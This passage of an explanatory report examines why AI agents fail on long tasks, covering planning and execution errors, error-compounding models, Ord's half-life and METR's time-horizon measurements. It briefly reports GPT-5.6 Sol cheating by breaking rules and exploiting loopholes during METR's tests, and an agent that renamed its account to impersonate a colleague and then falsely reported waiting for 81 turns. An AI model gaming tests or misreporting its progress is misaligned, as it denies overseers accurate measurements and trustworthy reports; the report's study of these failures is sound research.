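Apple's researchers then removed the River Crossing cases with six or more pairs and the Tower of Hanoi cases with more than 12 disks. Their main finding still holds. A solution for eight disks needs only about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen acknowledged that the collapse came well before the limit. Lawsen suggested that models were cutting long answers short, as some outputs stated. But Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight disks the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 of 255, so stopping early cannot alone explain the failures.

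Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the output explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the current position of the disks. The model still began to struggle at around eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they began to struggle at four. The copies often made only legal moves but went back and forth without solving the puzzle.

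The results for River Crossing were very different once the impossible cases were removed. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four, but struggled with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three. The smaller puzzles are harder because they have very few routes to a solution. The model's difficulty was therefore in finding a plan, not in the length of the solution, and giving it a plan might well have helped.

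The evidence suggests that models fail at Tower of Hanoi when carrying out the plan. They could write a program that solves the puzzle, so they already had the method, and giving it to them again made no difference. Sinha and colleagues also interpreted Apple's results this way. Apple's researchers excluded tools because they wanted to study reasoning, which is reasonable. But most agents can run code, and for them writing the program is a good way to carry out the plan.

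The limit of about eight disks has probably risen since Apple's test. GPT-5's plan of 1,729 steps and its 2,176 additions both involved far more steps than the 255 moves at which the models in that test failed. This evidence is indirect, because neither experiment included Tower of Hanoi.

### Stating the right action and taking another

An agent can also make mistakes when choosing what to do. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a game in which a model has 50 presses to collect as much reward as it can from several buttons. Each button gives a random reward with a different average, so the model has to balance pressing the best button so far against trying others that might be better.

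A standard method, called upper confidence bound or UCB, gives every button a score and always presses the one with the highest. In its usual form the score of a button is

average reward + √(2 ln *t* ÷ *n*),

where *t* is the total number of presses so far and *n* is the number of times the player has pressed that button. Suppose there have been 20 presses. A button with an average reward of 0.5 from ten presses scores about 1.27. Another with an average of only 0.2 from two presses scores about 1.93, so the method picks it, because so little is known about it.

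The researchers asked Google's Gemma2 27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, to write out this method, calculate the scores and then act on them. It identified the button with the highest score in 87% of its answers. Yet when its calculation was right, it pressed that button only 21% of the time. In 58% of cases (64% in the paper's introduction), it took the "greedy" option, the best button among those it had already tried. Schmied and colleagues called this a gap between knowing and doing.

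Greedy choices did lasting harm to performance. With ten buttons and 50 presses, the larger models tried only about six or seven buttons on average, and they stopped trying new ones after roughly the first ten presses. When the researchers made Gemma2 27B try every button at the start, it did almost as well as UCB. This suggests that it could choose sensibly once it had the information, but didn't gather enough on its own. In Bratman's terms, it settled too early and failed to reconsider.

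The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train the smaller Gemma2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, on their own reasoning and the resulting rewards. Both lost less reward after training, and the share of buttons the 2-billion model tried rose by 12 percentage points. Adding a bonus for pressing untried buttons during training raised that share from 50% to 70%. In noughts and crosses, the 2-billion model's average score against a random opponent rose from 0.15 to 0.75, where 1 is a win and −1 a loss.

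Schmied and colleagues concluded that the training narrowed the gap between knowing and doing. The gains in exploration support this but don't show how much the gap narrowed, because the researchers didn't train the 27-billion-parameter model that scored 87% and 21%. The trained models also still explored less well than UCB. The Gemma2 models are small and date from 2024, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to current agents. The experiment still shows that a model can write a correct rationale and then take an action that contradicts it, so reading an agent's reasoning is not a safe substitute for checking what it did.

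### Which weakness holds agents back?

Language models have progressed most clearly in planning, at least where the rules are fully specified. The evidence on execution is also encouraging. Models that reason before answering can follow much longer procedures, and self-conditioning disappeared in the one model family that Sinha and colleagues tested for it. But that test removed the earlier reasoning from the context, and the only errors left were wrong totals. A real agent's context may also contain mistaken notes, half-finished files and false reports of success, which the model often has to rely on.

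Sinha and colleagues read through failed runs that other researchers had annotated, looking for cases where an agent repeated earlier mistakes or misjudged its progress because of them. They estimated that this happened in about 48% of the failures in ALFWorld, the household game used to test ReAct, 33% in a simulated online shop and 20% in a set of general research questions. These figures are rough because judging whether a particular step was wrong is subjective in such tasks.

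Poor choices also persist in more recent agents. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to identify an actress from a film and then find out something else about her. Its first search returned her name, but it then ran three more searches on the same film. Each of those searches could look reasonable by itself, and a checker that examined only whether each action was valid would have found nothing wrong.

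A second model, trained to watch such agents and step in when they went off course, raised scores by 6.66 points across seven sets of questions. It intervened less than once per task on average, and the agent's own model stayed unchanged, so the agents could evidently have answered more questions than they did. But part of the gain may come from the second model's planning, so the experiment doesn't isolate choice as well as the game with buttons. These studies include no comparable measurement of how often a leading model of 2026 states the right action and takes another, so choice remains the least understood of the three weaknesses.

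## Why does reliability fall as tasks get longer?

Whether an agent's mistakes come from planning, execution or choice, a longer task gives it more chances to make them. In the simplest model of this effect, each step succeeds with the same probability *p*, the steps are independent, and one error ruins the run. The probability of completing *n* steps is then *pⁿ*. To find the longest task that an agent completes with probability *s*, set *pⁿ* equal to *s* and solve:

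*n* = ln *s* ÷ ln *p*

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right has a 50% chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of finishing a task of about 693 steps.

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | fewer than 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

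When errors are rare, the 50% length is roughly 0.69 divided by the per-step error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length. Improving per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.5% would look trivial on a test of single steps, but it raises the 50% length from 69 steps to 138. Sinha and colleagues' *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* refers to this effect in its title.

### LeCun's argument that errors must compound

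Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, applied the same arithmetic to language models. According to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, his slides assumed that each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. If errors are independent, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. LeCun accepted that training could make *e* smaller, but he held that this probability would always fall exponentially with length for models that write one token at a time.

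Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculated that the chance of a correct answer falls to 50% after about 70 tokens if the error rate per token is 1%, and after about 700 if it is 0.1%. The algebra is sound, but it assumes that the error rate is constant, that errors are independent, and that the model never recovers from one. The last assumption is the weakest. *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* pointed out that a model that writes out its reasoning can reach a wrong answer, revise it and end with the right one.

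GPT-5 wrote a valid plan of 1,729 steps, or about 17,000 tokens at ten tokens per step. If it couldn't recover from errors, it would need an error rate of about 0.004% per token to have an even chance of writing a valid plan that long. Either its error rate is close to that or it corrects some errors along the way, and we can't tell which from the formula alone.

### What recovery changes

Recovery is easy to add to the model. At each step, an agent that is on track goes off track with probability *a*, and one that is off track gets back with probability *r*. If the agent starts on track, the probability that it is on track after *n* steps is

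*r*/(*a* + *r*) + [*a*/(*a* + *r*)] × (1 − *a* − *r*)ⁿ

As *n* grows, the part raised to the power *n* approaches zero and the probability settles at *r*/(*a* + *r*). With an error rate of 1% and no repair, 0.004% of runs are still on track after 1,000 steps. A repair rate of 20% raises that to 95%, and it stays there even after a million steps. With a repair rate of 1% the figure is 50%, and with 0.1% it is 9%. In this model, a long run is likely to be on track at the end only if the agent repairs errors much faster than it makes them.

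Some errors can't be repaired, though, such as a payment to the wrong supplier. If a fraction *u* of errors is permanent, the chance of avoiding them all is roughly (1 − *ua*)ⁿ, which again falls exponentially as the number of steps grows. An agent that repairs nine errors in ten can then work about ten times as long before failing as one that repairs none, the same gain as raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9%.

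Real agents repair far fewer of their errors. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) identified 1,403 errors in 1,259 recorded runs and tracked whether the agents recovered from each one. Agents operating a computer through its screen recovered from 54.8% of their errors without help, and agents on a separate set of web tasks recovered from 32.8%. Recovery typically took two or three steps. At an error rate of 1%, these recovery rates would extend the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time from 69 steps to about 153 for the computer-use agents and 103 for the web agents. This calculation assumes that every unrepaired error makes the task fail, so it underestimates the length for tasks that tolerate small mistakes.

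The way an error appears probably affects whether the agent fixes it. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (2026) models two kinds of error with separate recovery rates. A malformed command produces an error message, whereas a well-formed command that does the wrong thing runs without one.

Yet agents also ignore evidence available to them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to trace the origin of the error in 95 failed runs. Half of the errors began in the first 18% of the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence contradicting the mistaken belief appeared before the failure, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents recover.

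Wang and colleagues describe a run that illustrates a repair rate near zero. An agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The two-state model may even overestimate such an agent's reliability, because it leaves out self-conditioning, the tendency of earlier errors to cause more.

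### Ord's half-life

Real tasks rarely divide into countable steps, so Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measured length in human working time. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, used results from METR, a research organisation that tests agents on tasks that it also times with human experts. He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a human would need. In survival analysis, the study of how long things last before they fail, this chance is the *hazard rate*. A constant hazard gives the agent a half-life *h*, like a radioactive isotope, and it completes a task of length *t* with probability

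*S*(*t*) = 0.5^(*t*/*h*)

Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. The model also predicts how much an agent's horizon shrinks as the required reliability rises. The 80% horizon should be ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5 = 0.322 times the 50% horizon, or about a third. The 90% horizon should be about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% about a seventieth.

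Ord suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks, and that an agent fails the whole task if it fails any one of them. The subtasks don't have to be the same length. An agent is as likely to complete one hour-long task as six ten-minute tasks in a row. If this is right, agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. Human success rates fell more slowly with task length than a constant hazard (the same risk of failure in every minute) predicts. This could mean that people are better at correcting themselves, though Ord noted that it could also come from pooling people of different ability.

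Ord's model came fairly close for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in the data at the time. It predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes from the agent's 50% horizon of 59 minutes, and METR measured 15. Across agents, however, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, while Ord's model predicts about three times shorter.

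Claude Opus 4.5 departed further from the prediction. In late 2025 METR estimated the model's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, so its 80% horizon should have been about 93 minutes, but the measured figure was 27 minutes. The 50% estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. The predicted 80% horizon falls to 35 minutes at the bottom of that range, so chance could explain much of the gap in this one case.

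### Tasks that always succeed and tasks that always fail

Repeated attempts at the same task reveal a more serious problem for the half-life. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. These tasks are close to its 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes.

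METR normally runs each task six times. If the agent had a 50% chance of success on every attempt at tasks near the horizon, all six attempts would end the same way on only about 3% of those tasks. In fact, they ended the same way on about two-thirds of them. The 50% horizon is therefore largely an average over tasks the agent can do and tasks it can't, and reflects luck on each attempt much less. Running the agent again helps only on the remaining third, where some attempts succeeded and others failed.

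*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites a similar result from a test of customer-service agents. GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of single attempts. If the attempts were independent and the tasks equally hard, it would succeed in all eight attempts 2% of the time, but it did so 25% of the time.

### Does the chance of failure fall during a task?

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant hazard. Another researcher had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, the standard next step up in complexity:

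*S*(*t*) = exp[−(*t*/*λ*)ᵏ]

Here *λ* sets the overall scale, and *k* determines whether the hazard stays constant (*k* = 1), rises (*k* > 1) or falls (*k* < 1) as a task goes on. The estimates of *k* for AI agents clustered around 0.6, and the one for humans was 0.37. People would therefore do better than agents with the same 50% horizon on very long tasks, and worse on very short ones.

*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* offers another explanation, in which a task's length acts as a difficulty rating, like a chess opponent's rating. In the model's simplest form, an agent with horizon *h* completes a task of length *t* with probability *h*/(*h* + *t*). Agents fail more often at longer tasks because those tasks are harder, and the risk of failure need not accumulate as the agent works. This table compares the 80% horizons that each model implies, using *k* = 0.6 for the Weibull curve.

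| Model | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 19 minutes | 93 minutes |
| Falling hazard | 9 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Difficulty rating | 15 minutes | 72 minutes |
| METR's measurement | 15 minutes | 27 minutes |

No row matches both agents. The models differ even more at high reliability. According to Ord, the 99% horizon is one-twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under the curve METR uses, and the data can't show which curve is right. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

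A falling hazard may also reflect a mix of easy and hard tasks, rather than agents becoming less likely to fail as they work. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a half-life of eight hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes. Average success is 58% on one-hour tasks. A constant hazard would predict 34% on two-hour tasks, but the average is 45%, because nearly all the successes on longer tasks come from the easy half. The hazard seems to fall even though it is constant within every task. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper, and METR's finding about GPT-5 makes it likely.

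*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proved that any METR success curve that declines gently enough is equally compatible with a falling, constant or rising hazard within each task. Repeated attempts can help distinguish these possibilities. If the hazard is constant within tasks, the chance that two attempts at a one-hour task both succeed equals the chance that one attempt at a two-hour task succeeds. In the example above, both are 45%. For the leading models in METR's data, the matching single task was typically only about 1.3 to 1.4 times as long as the repeated one, rather than twice as long, which suggests a rising hazard. But in the newer data, this result was no longer clear when Zhao used only tasks that people had actually timed.

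It also assumes that the opening steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps in a short one. Zhao tested this with chains of calculations in which each answer feeds into the next. The small model Qwen3-8B attempted 100 chains eight times at each of two lengths. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts when the chain ended there, but in only 573 when the chain continued to 48. Another small model, gpt-oss-20b, was 31.5 percentage points less likely to get the first 48 steps right when the chain continued to 96.

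The longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for most of the drop in Qwen3-8B and about half in gpt-oss-20b, though for Qwen3-8B they added only 144 tokens. A long task can therefore be harder from the start, before any errors accumulate. The test was narrow and used no tools, so the effect may differ in working agents.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) also reports that the hazard rate, the risk of failure at each point in a task, accelerates as tasks get longer. It advises companies to plan for lower reliability than the constant-error formula predicts. Chen and colleagues consider it an open question whether any general theory of long-task reliability is possible.

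### Why the kind of work matters

Khanal and colleagues measured the decline in different kinds of work. They ran ten openly available models on 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing, which they grouped by estimated human time from under five minutes to over two hours. Each model attempted each task three times in a basic ReAct loop and three times in a harness that added a notepad, for a total of 23,392 completed runs. They used four measures:

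- The *reliability decay curve* tracks how often repeated attempts all succeed as tasks get longer.
- The *graceful degradation score* gives partial credit for finished subtasks, weighted by importance.
- The *variance amplification factor* compares how much success rates vary on longer and shorter tasks.
- The *meltdown onset point* is the first step at which the agent's choice of tools becomes disorganised.

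In the basic loop, average success fell from 76.3% on the shortest tasks to 52.1% on the longest. The average partial-credit score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 for software and from 0.80 to 0.63 for web research, but barely changed for document processing, from 0.74 to 0.71. This is probably because the time a task takes a person is a poor guide to the number of steps an agent needs. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, while a software task of the same length needs 15 to 25.

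Variation increased most for the strongest models, because the weakest failed nearly every long task. The strongest also had the most meltdowns, which occurred in up to 19% of DeepSeek V3's runs on the longest tasks. Khanal and colleagues attributed this to more ambitious strategies. However, their measure defines a meltdown as a disorderly mix of tools in the last five calls, so it would miss an agent stuck repeating a single call.

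They also concluded that success falls faster than *pⁿ* predicts, but their own averages don't support this. They treated a "long" task as four short ones, which predicts a success rate of 0.758⁴, or 33%, for Qwen3 30B. That model did worse, at 22%, but the ten models together averaged 50.5% against a predicted 34%, and DeepSeek V3 reached 85% against a predicted 74%.

Khanal and colleagues found that the share of runs in which GLM-4.5 Air stopped before finishing the first subtask rose from 1% on the shortest tasks to 25% on the longest. They took this as a sign that errors persist once made. But the increase fits Zhao's finding at least as well, since these runs failed at the very beginning.

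### A million steps without an error

Khanal and colleagues recommended splitting long tasks into short ones. They estimated that this could raise Qwen3 30B's success rate on the longest tasks from 34% towards 76%, its rate on short tasks. But 76% is the chance of completing one piece. If a task is split into four pieces that must all succeed, the chance of completing the whole task is 33%, so splitting alone doesn't improve on the original 34%.

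Checking each piece helps. If a check catches every failure and the agent can retry once, each piece succeeds 94% of the time and all four succeed 79% of the time. This assumes that a retry is independent of the first attempt, but METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that it often isn't.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took this approach to its limit. Their system, MAKER, solved Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, without a single mistake. The models in Apple's study had failed at around eight disks. MAKER used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason before answering, and handled each move as follows:

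1. The software sends the model a strategy for the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move.
2. The model returns one move and the position that results.
3. The software discards the answer if it is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format.
4. It collects more answers until one is three votes ahead of every other, then uses that answer to set up the next request.

Suppose the model gives the right answer with probability *p* and otherwise always gives the same wrong one, which is the worst case for voting. With a required lead of *k* votes, the right answer wins with probability

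1 ÷ [1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ]

If the model makes one error in 1,000 and the required lead, *k*, is three votes, the vote picks the wrong move about once in a billion moves. The chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves is about 99.9%, compared with practically zero for a single answer per move. With a lead of two votes, the chance would be only about 35%. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so even a much longer task needs only slightly more voting per move.

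Splitting the task so finely keeps the prompt from growing as the run continues, because each request contains only the current position. Meyerson and colleagues found that the error rate per move stayed stable as they added disks. Splitting also keeps answers short, which makes them easy to compare. If each request asked for many moves, two answers would rarely match exactly, and the computation needed to reach agreement would rise exponentially with the number of moves per request.

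Voting fails if the model keeps making the same mistake, so the software discards answers that are suspiciously long or badly formatted. The error rate rose from around one in 1,000 to about one in ten once answers passed roughly 700 tokens. Discarding suspicious answers reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong, though one move still took 18 rounds of voting.

Few tasks meet the conditions that made this possible. The researchers supplied the strategy and defined the steps in advance, and the model could choose its next move from the position of the disks. An agent repairing software, by contrast, may need to remember why an earlier fix failed. Voting also requires checking whether answers match. Software can compare Hanoi moves character by character, but two correct repairs to a program may look completely different. Meyerson and colleagues suggested using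 a language model to judge whether such answers are equivalent, but that judge would also make errors. Voting on steps also can't catch a faulty strategy, because the answers would all follow that strategy and agree.

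## How long a task can agents complete, and what does that measure show?

Ord tested the half-life model using time horizons measured by METR. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given probability, where length is the time the task takes a human. METR's plot of these horizons against model release dates has become one of the best-known charts of AI progress, and people often misread it.

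### How METR measures a time horizon

Most of METR's tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each comes with instructions and a program that marks the result. A short task might be looking up a fact. A long one, described in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, is to speed up a Python program by moving its calculations to a graphics processor, which takes a specialist about eight hours. The procedure has four steps:

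1. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, attempt each task as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents.
2. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so that attempts of one hour and four hours average out at two hours. Where it has no reliable times, it uses an estimate.
3. An agent attempts each task several times, and the program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
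4. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task, then reads off the lengths at which that chance is 50% and 80%.

The curve is logistic. If *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* minutes, then

ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)] = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*

Here *α* reflects the agent's ability, and *β* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Each doubling of length multiplies the odds of success, *p*/(1 − *p*), by the same factor. The odds are even at the 50% horizon and four to one at the 80% horizon.

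On METR's original tasks, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 137 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. Going from 25 minutes to 137 takes about 2.45 doublings, so each doubling of task length multiplies GPT-5's odds of success by about 0.57. At that rate, GPT-5 would have a 94% chance of completing a five-minute task and a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour one.

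The logistic curve summarises results but doesn't explain why agents fail. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applied the method to mathematical programming puzzles, calls the logistic form a convenience. The AI models ranked in nearly the same order under an exponential decay, which Ord's half-life model uses.

### What counts as a long task

The horizon measures how difficult a task an agent can complete, not how long the agent can run or how long it will take. On tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people, partly because they often write code in one go and need to look up fewer things. So an agent with a 12-hour horizon may finish a task that takes a person 12 hours in an afternoon.

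METR treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than one long task, because a thousand people could each solve one. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. Such a task can't be split up in advance, so the agent has to keep track of its own earlier work.

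The human times also come from people who are new to the task. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer, and thinks its figures probably overestimate how long an expert would need. A developer who knows the code might finish a two-hour task much sooner. So an agent with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do what an experienced employee does in a day.

A time horizon measured on software tasks does not apply to other work. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields but very different horizons, and it expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks. The measure may not work at all in some fields. On questions about videos, METR found that the time people needed was only weakly related to whether models succeeded.

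### Results from March 2025 to May 2026

METR introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), an earlier version of the paper on software tasks. A model's horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that the model can complete with a 50% success rate. The horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Even with the shortest tasks excluded, the growth rate from 2023 to 2025 was within 11% of the longer trend.

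METR revised its estimates in January 2026 with *Time Horizon 1.1*, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR also corrected or removed tasks that were confusing, wrongly scored or easy to cheat on. This table gives some 50% horizons before and after the revision.

| Model | Original tasks | Revised tasks | 95% interval, revised tasks |
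|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5 minutes | 4 minutes | 2 to 7 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 |
| o3 | 1 hour 34 | 2 hours 1 | 1 hour 14 to 3 hours 21 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 18 | 3 hours 34 | 1 hour 57 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 | 5 hours 20 | 2 hours 50 to 12 hours 9 |

The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, though METR had to reuse its old estimates for the earliest models. For models released since 2023, it fell from 165 days to 131, and for those released since 2024, from 109 to 89. The models were the same, but the revision lowered the estimates for early versions of GPT-4 and raised those for recent models, which made the trend steeper. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the growth rate depends to some extent on which tasks are in the suite.

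METR also changed the software it uses to run agents, and tested five models on the original tasks with both systems. o3's horizon was 94 minutes on the old system and 78 on the new one, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. The intervals around these figures overlap widely, and most of the differences could be chance. But o3 and GPT-4o scored significantly better on the old system, so a horizon depends on the software as well as the model.

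Within a few weeks, models began to become too capable for the larger suite to measure well. In January, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who later joined METR, predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) concluded that this forecast had been much too low.

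The interval was wide because Opus 4.6 succeeded at most of the tasks. To locate the point where an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs many tasks on both sides of it, but it had few that were hard enough. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) noted that most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned on the chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

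### GPT-5.6 Sol and the treatment of cheating

A month later, cheating had become a problem as well as the length of the tasks. OpenAI gave METR early access to GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR (2026) detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had run in its ReAct harness. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR normally counts an attempt as a failure if the model breaks the rules or exploits a loophole. There were so many of these attempts that the result depended largely on how they were scored.

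| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours |
| Counted as successes | More than 270 hours |

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, and counting it as a success assumes that it could. Excluding these attempts avoids both assumptions but removes the data for several of the longest tasks. R&D World reports the resulting interval as 13 to 11,400 hours. METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

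The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. At the growth rate METR measured in January, that gap would represent about 20 months of progress. Both figures come from the same attempts by the same model, so an extra decimal place in any horizon estimate from this period adds very little information.

### The November 2026 update

On 20 November METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). To assess how far models could automate AI research, the researchers added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and others that are more open-ended and depend on judgement.

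On tasks with checkable answers, the exponential growth continued. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, and that the newest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could complete tasks that take a person about a working week. At that rate, the horizon grows roughly tenfold in a year, compared with about 3.3-fold at the original paper's seven-month doubling time.

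These figures agree with the earlier ones. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months from then, it would reach 40 hours in early October 2026. The new doubling time also falls between the 131 and 89 days that METR had calculated in January, so it isn't clear evidence of further acceleration. The human times are the weak point, because most of those for the new tasks are estimates.

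The models did less well when the work called for judgement. In one task, they had to design a new evaluation of AI systems that METR could use in its own research. METR's staff scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review.

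Yet the models had improved at this kind of work too. A year earlier, METR had rated their evaluation designs "clearly below the bar", but Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar". The bar is presumably lower than METR's standard for adopting a design, since its staff found no use for any of the designs.

The results fit a common explanation of recent progress, that it comes from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. This training is harder to use when success is vague or takes a long time to become clear, as with choosing a research direction. The results don't show whether judgement is improving more slowly or at a similar pace from a lower starting point, because METR has only a few judgement tasks and a doubling time can't be calculated from ratings such as "borderline". METR researcher Matt Putz told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder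 to study, and especially to quantify".

### Does the curve have the right shape?

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an agent by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this assumption on the 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced the straight line in METR's formula with a flexible curve, the same for every model, and fitted its shape to the data.

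The curve was close to straight for most lengths but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. For a model, a typical half-hour task in METR's suite is barely harder than a typical two-minute one. Raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

To check that their curve wasn't just fitting noise, the statisticians hid one group of tasks at a time and predicted its results from the rest. Their method did better than the standard one on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the improvement was for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates fell outside METR's 95% intervals. The models in that range are older, so the correction matters more for the history of the trend than for today's leading models.

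Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. They calculated a score for each model's general ability on the tasks, without converting it into minutes. When they rescaled these scores to fit METR's chart, the results were almost identical to METR's figures. METR's figures may therefore be a good measure of ability even where they aren't accurate as times.

METR found that GPT-5's repeated attempts at a task tend to end the same way, and the analysis also finds this pattern across the whole set of models. Under the standard method, one model's attempts at one task should all end the same way about 60% of the time, but they did so 83% of the time.

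This matters most for longer tasks. Another flat stretch there could make a small improvement look like a large one, and a steep stretch could make real progress look like a stall. METR's straight line wouldn't show either one, so a measured horizon of one week doesn't by itself show how much harder a two-week horizon would be to reach.

A different criticism is that METR understates agents' abilities by holding them to a fixed success rate, when people also fail long tasks. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes a horizon based on the longest tasks that a model completes more reliably than the people METR timed. By that measure, the horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period.

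The comparison with people is reasonable, but the resulting number is fragile. It depends on where two curves cross, and if their slopes are similar, a small error in either curve moves that point a long way. It also depends on why people failed, because a contractor who gives up on a task after several hours might have finished it with a stronger reason to continue.

### How accurate are the human times?

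METR treats the human time for each task as exact, although that time is often based on a few attempts. In the current suite, 29% of tasks have no valid measured time and use an expert's estimate instead. Estimates are much more common for long tasks, as METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), Ofir Reich, who posts as ErnestScribbler, worked out how much these errors matter. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the intervals around the horizons by 14%. If all the times were wrong in the same direction, by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, presumably because METR's averages include only people good enough to finish.

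The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because errors that scale every task's length by the same factor shift the whole trend up or down without changing its slope. For example, if every task really takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon doubles, but the doubling time stays the same.

An error that grows with task length would change the slope. For example, METR might have assigned its strongest professionals to its hardest tasks. Long tasks would then look shorter than they are for a typical professional, which would hide some of the growth. Reich couldn't test this without more data and asked METR to provide it.

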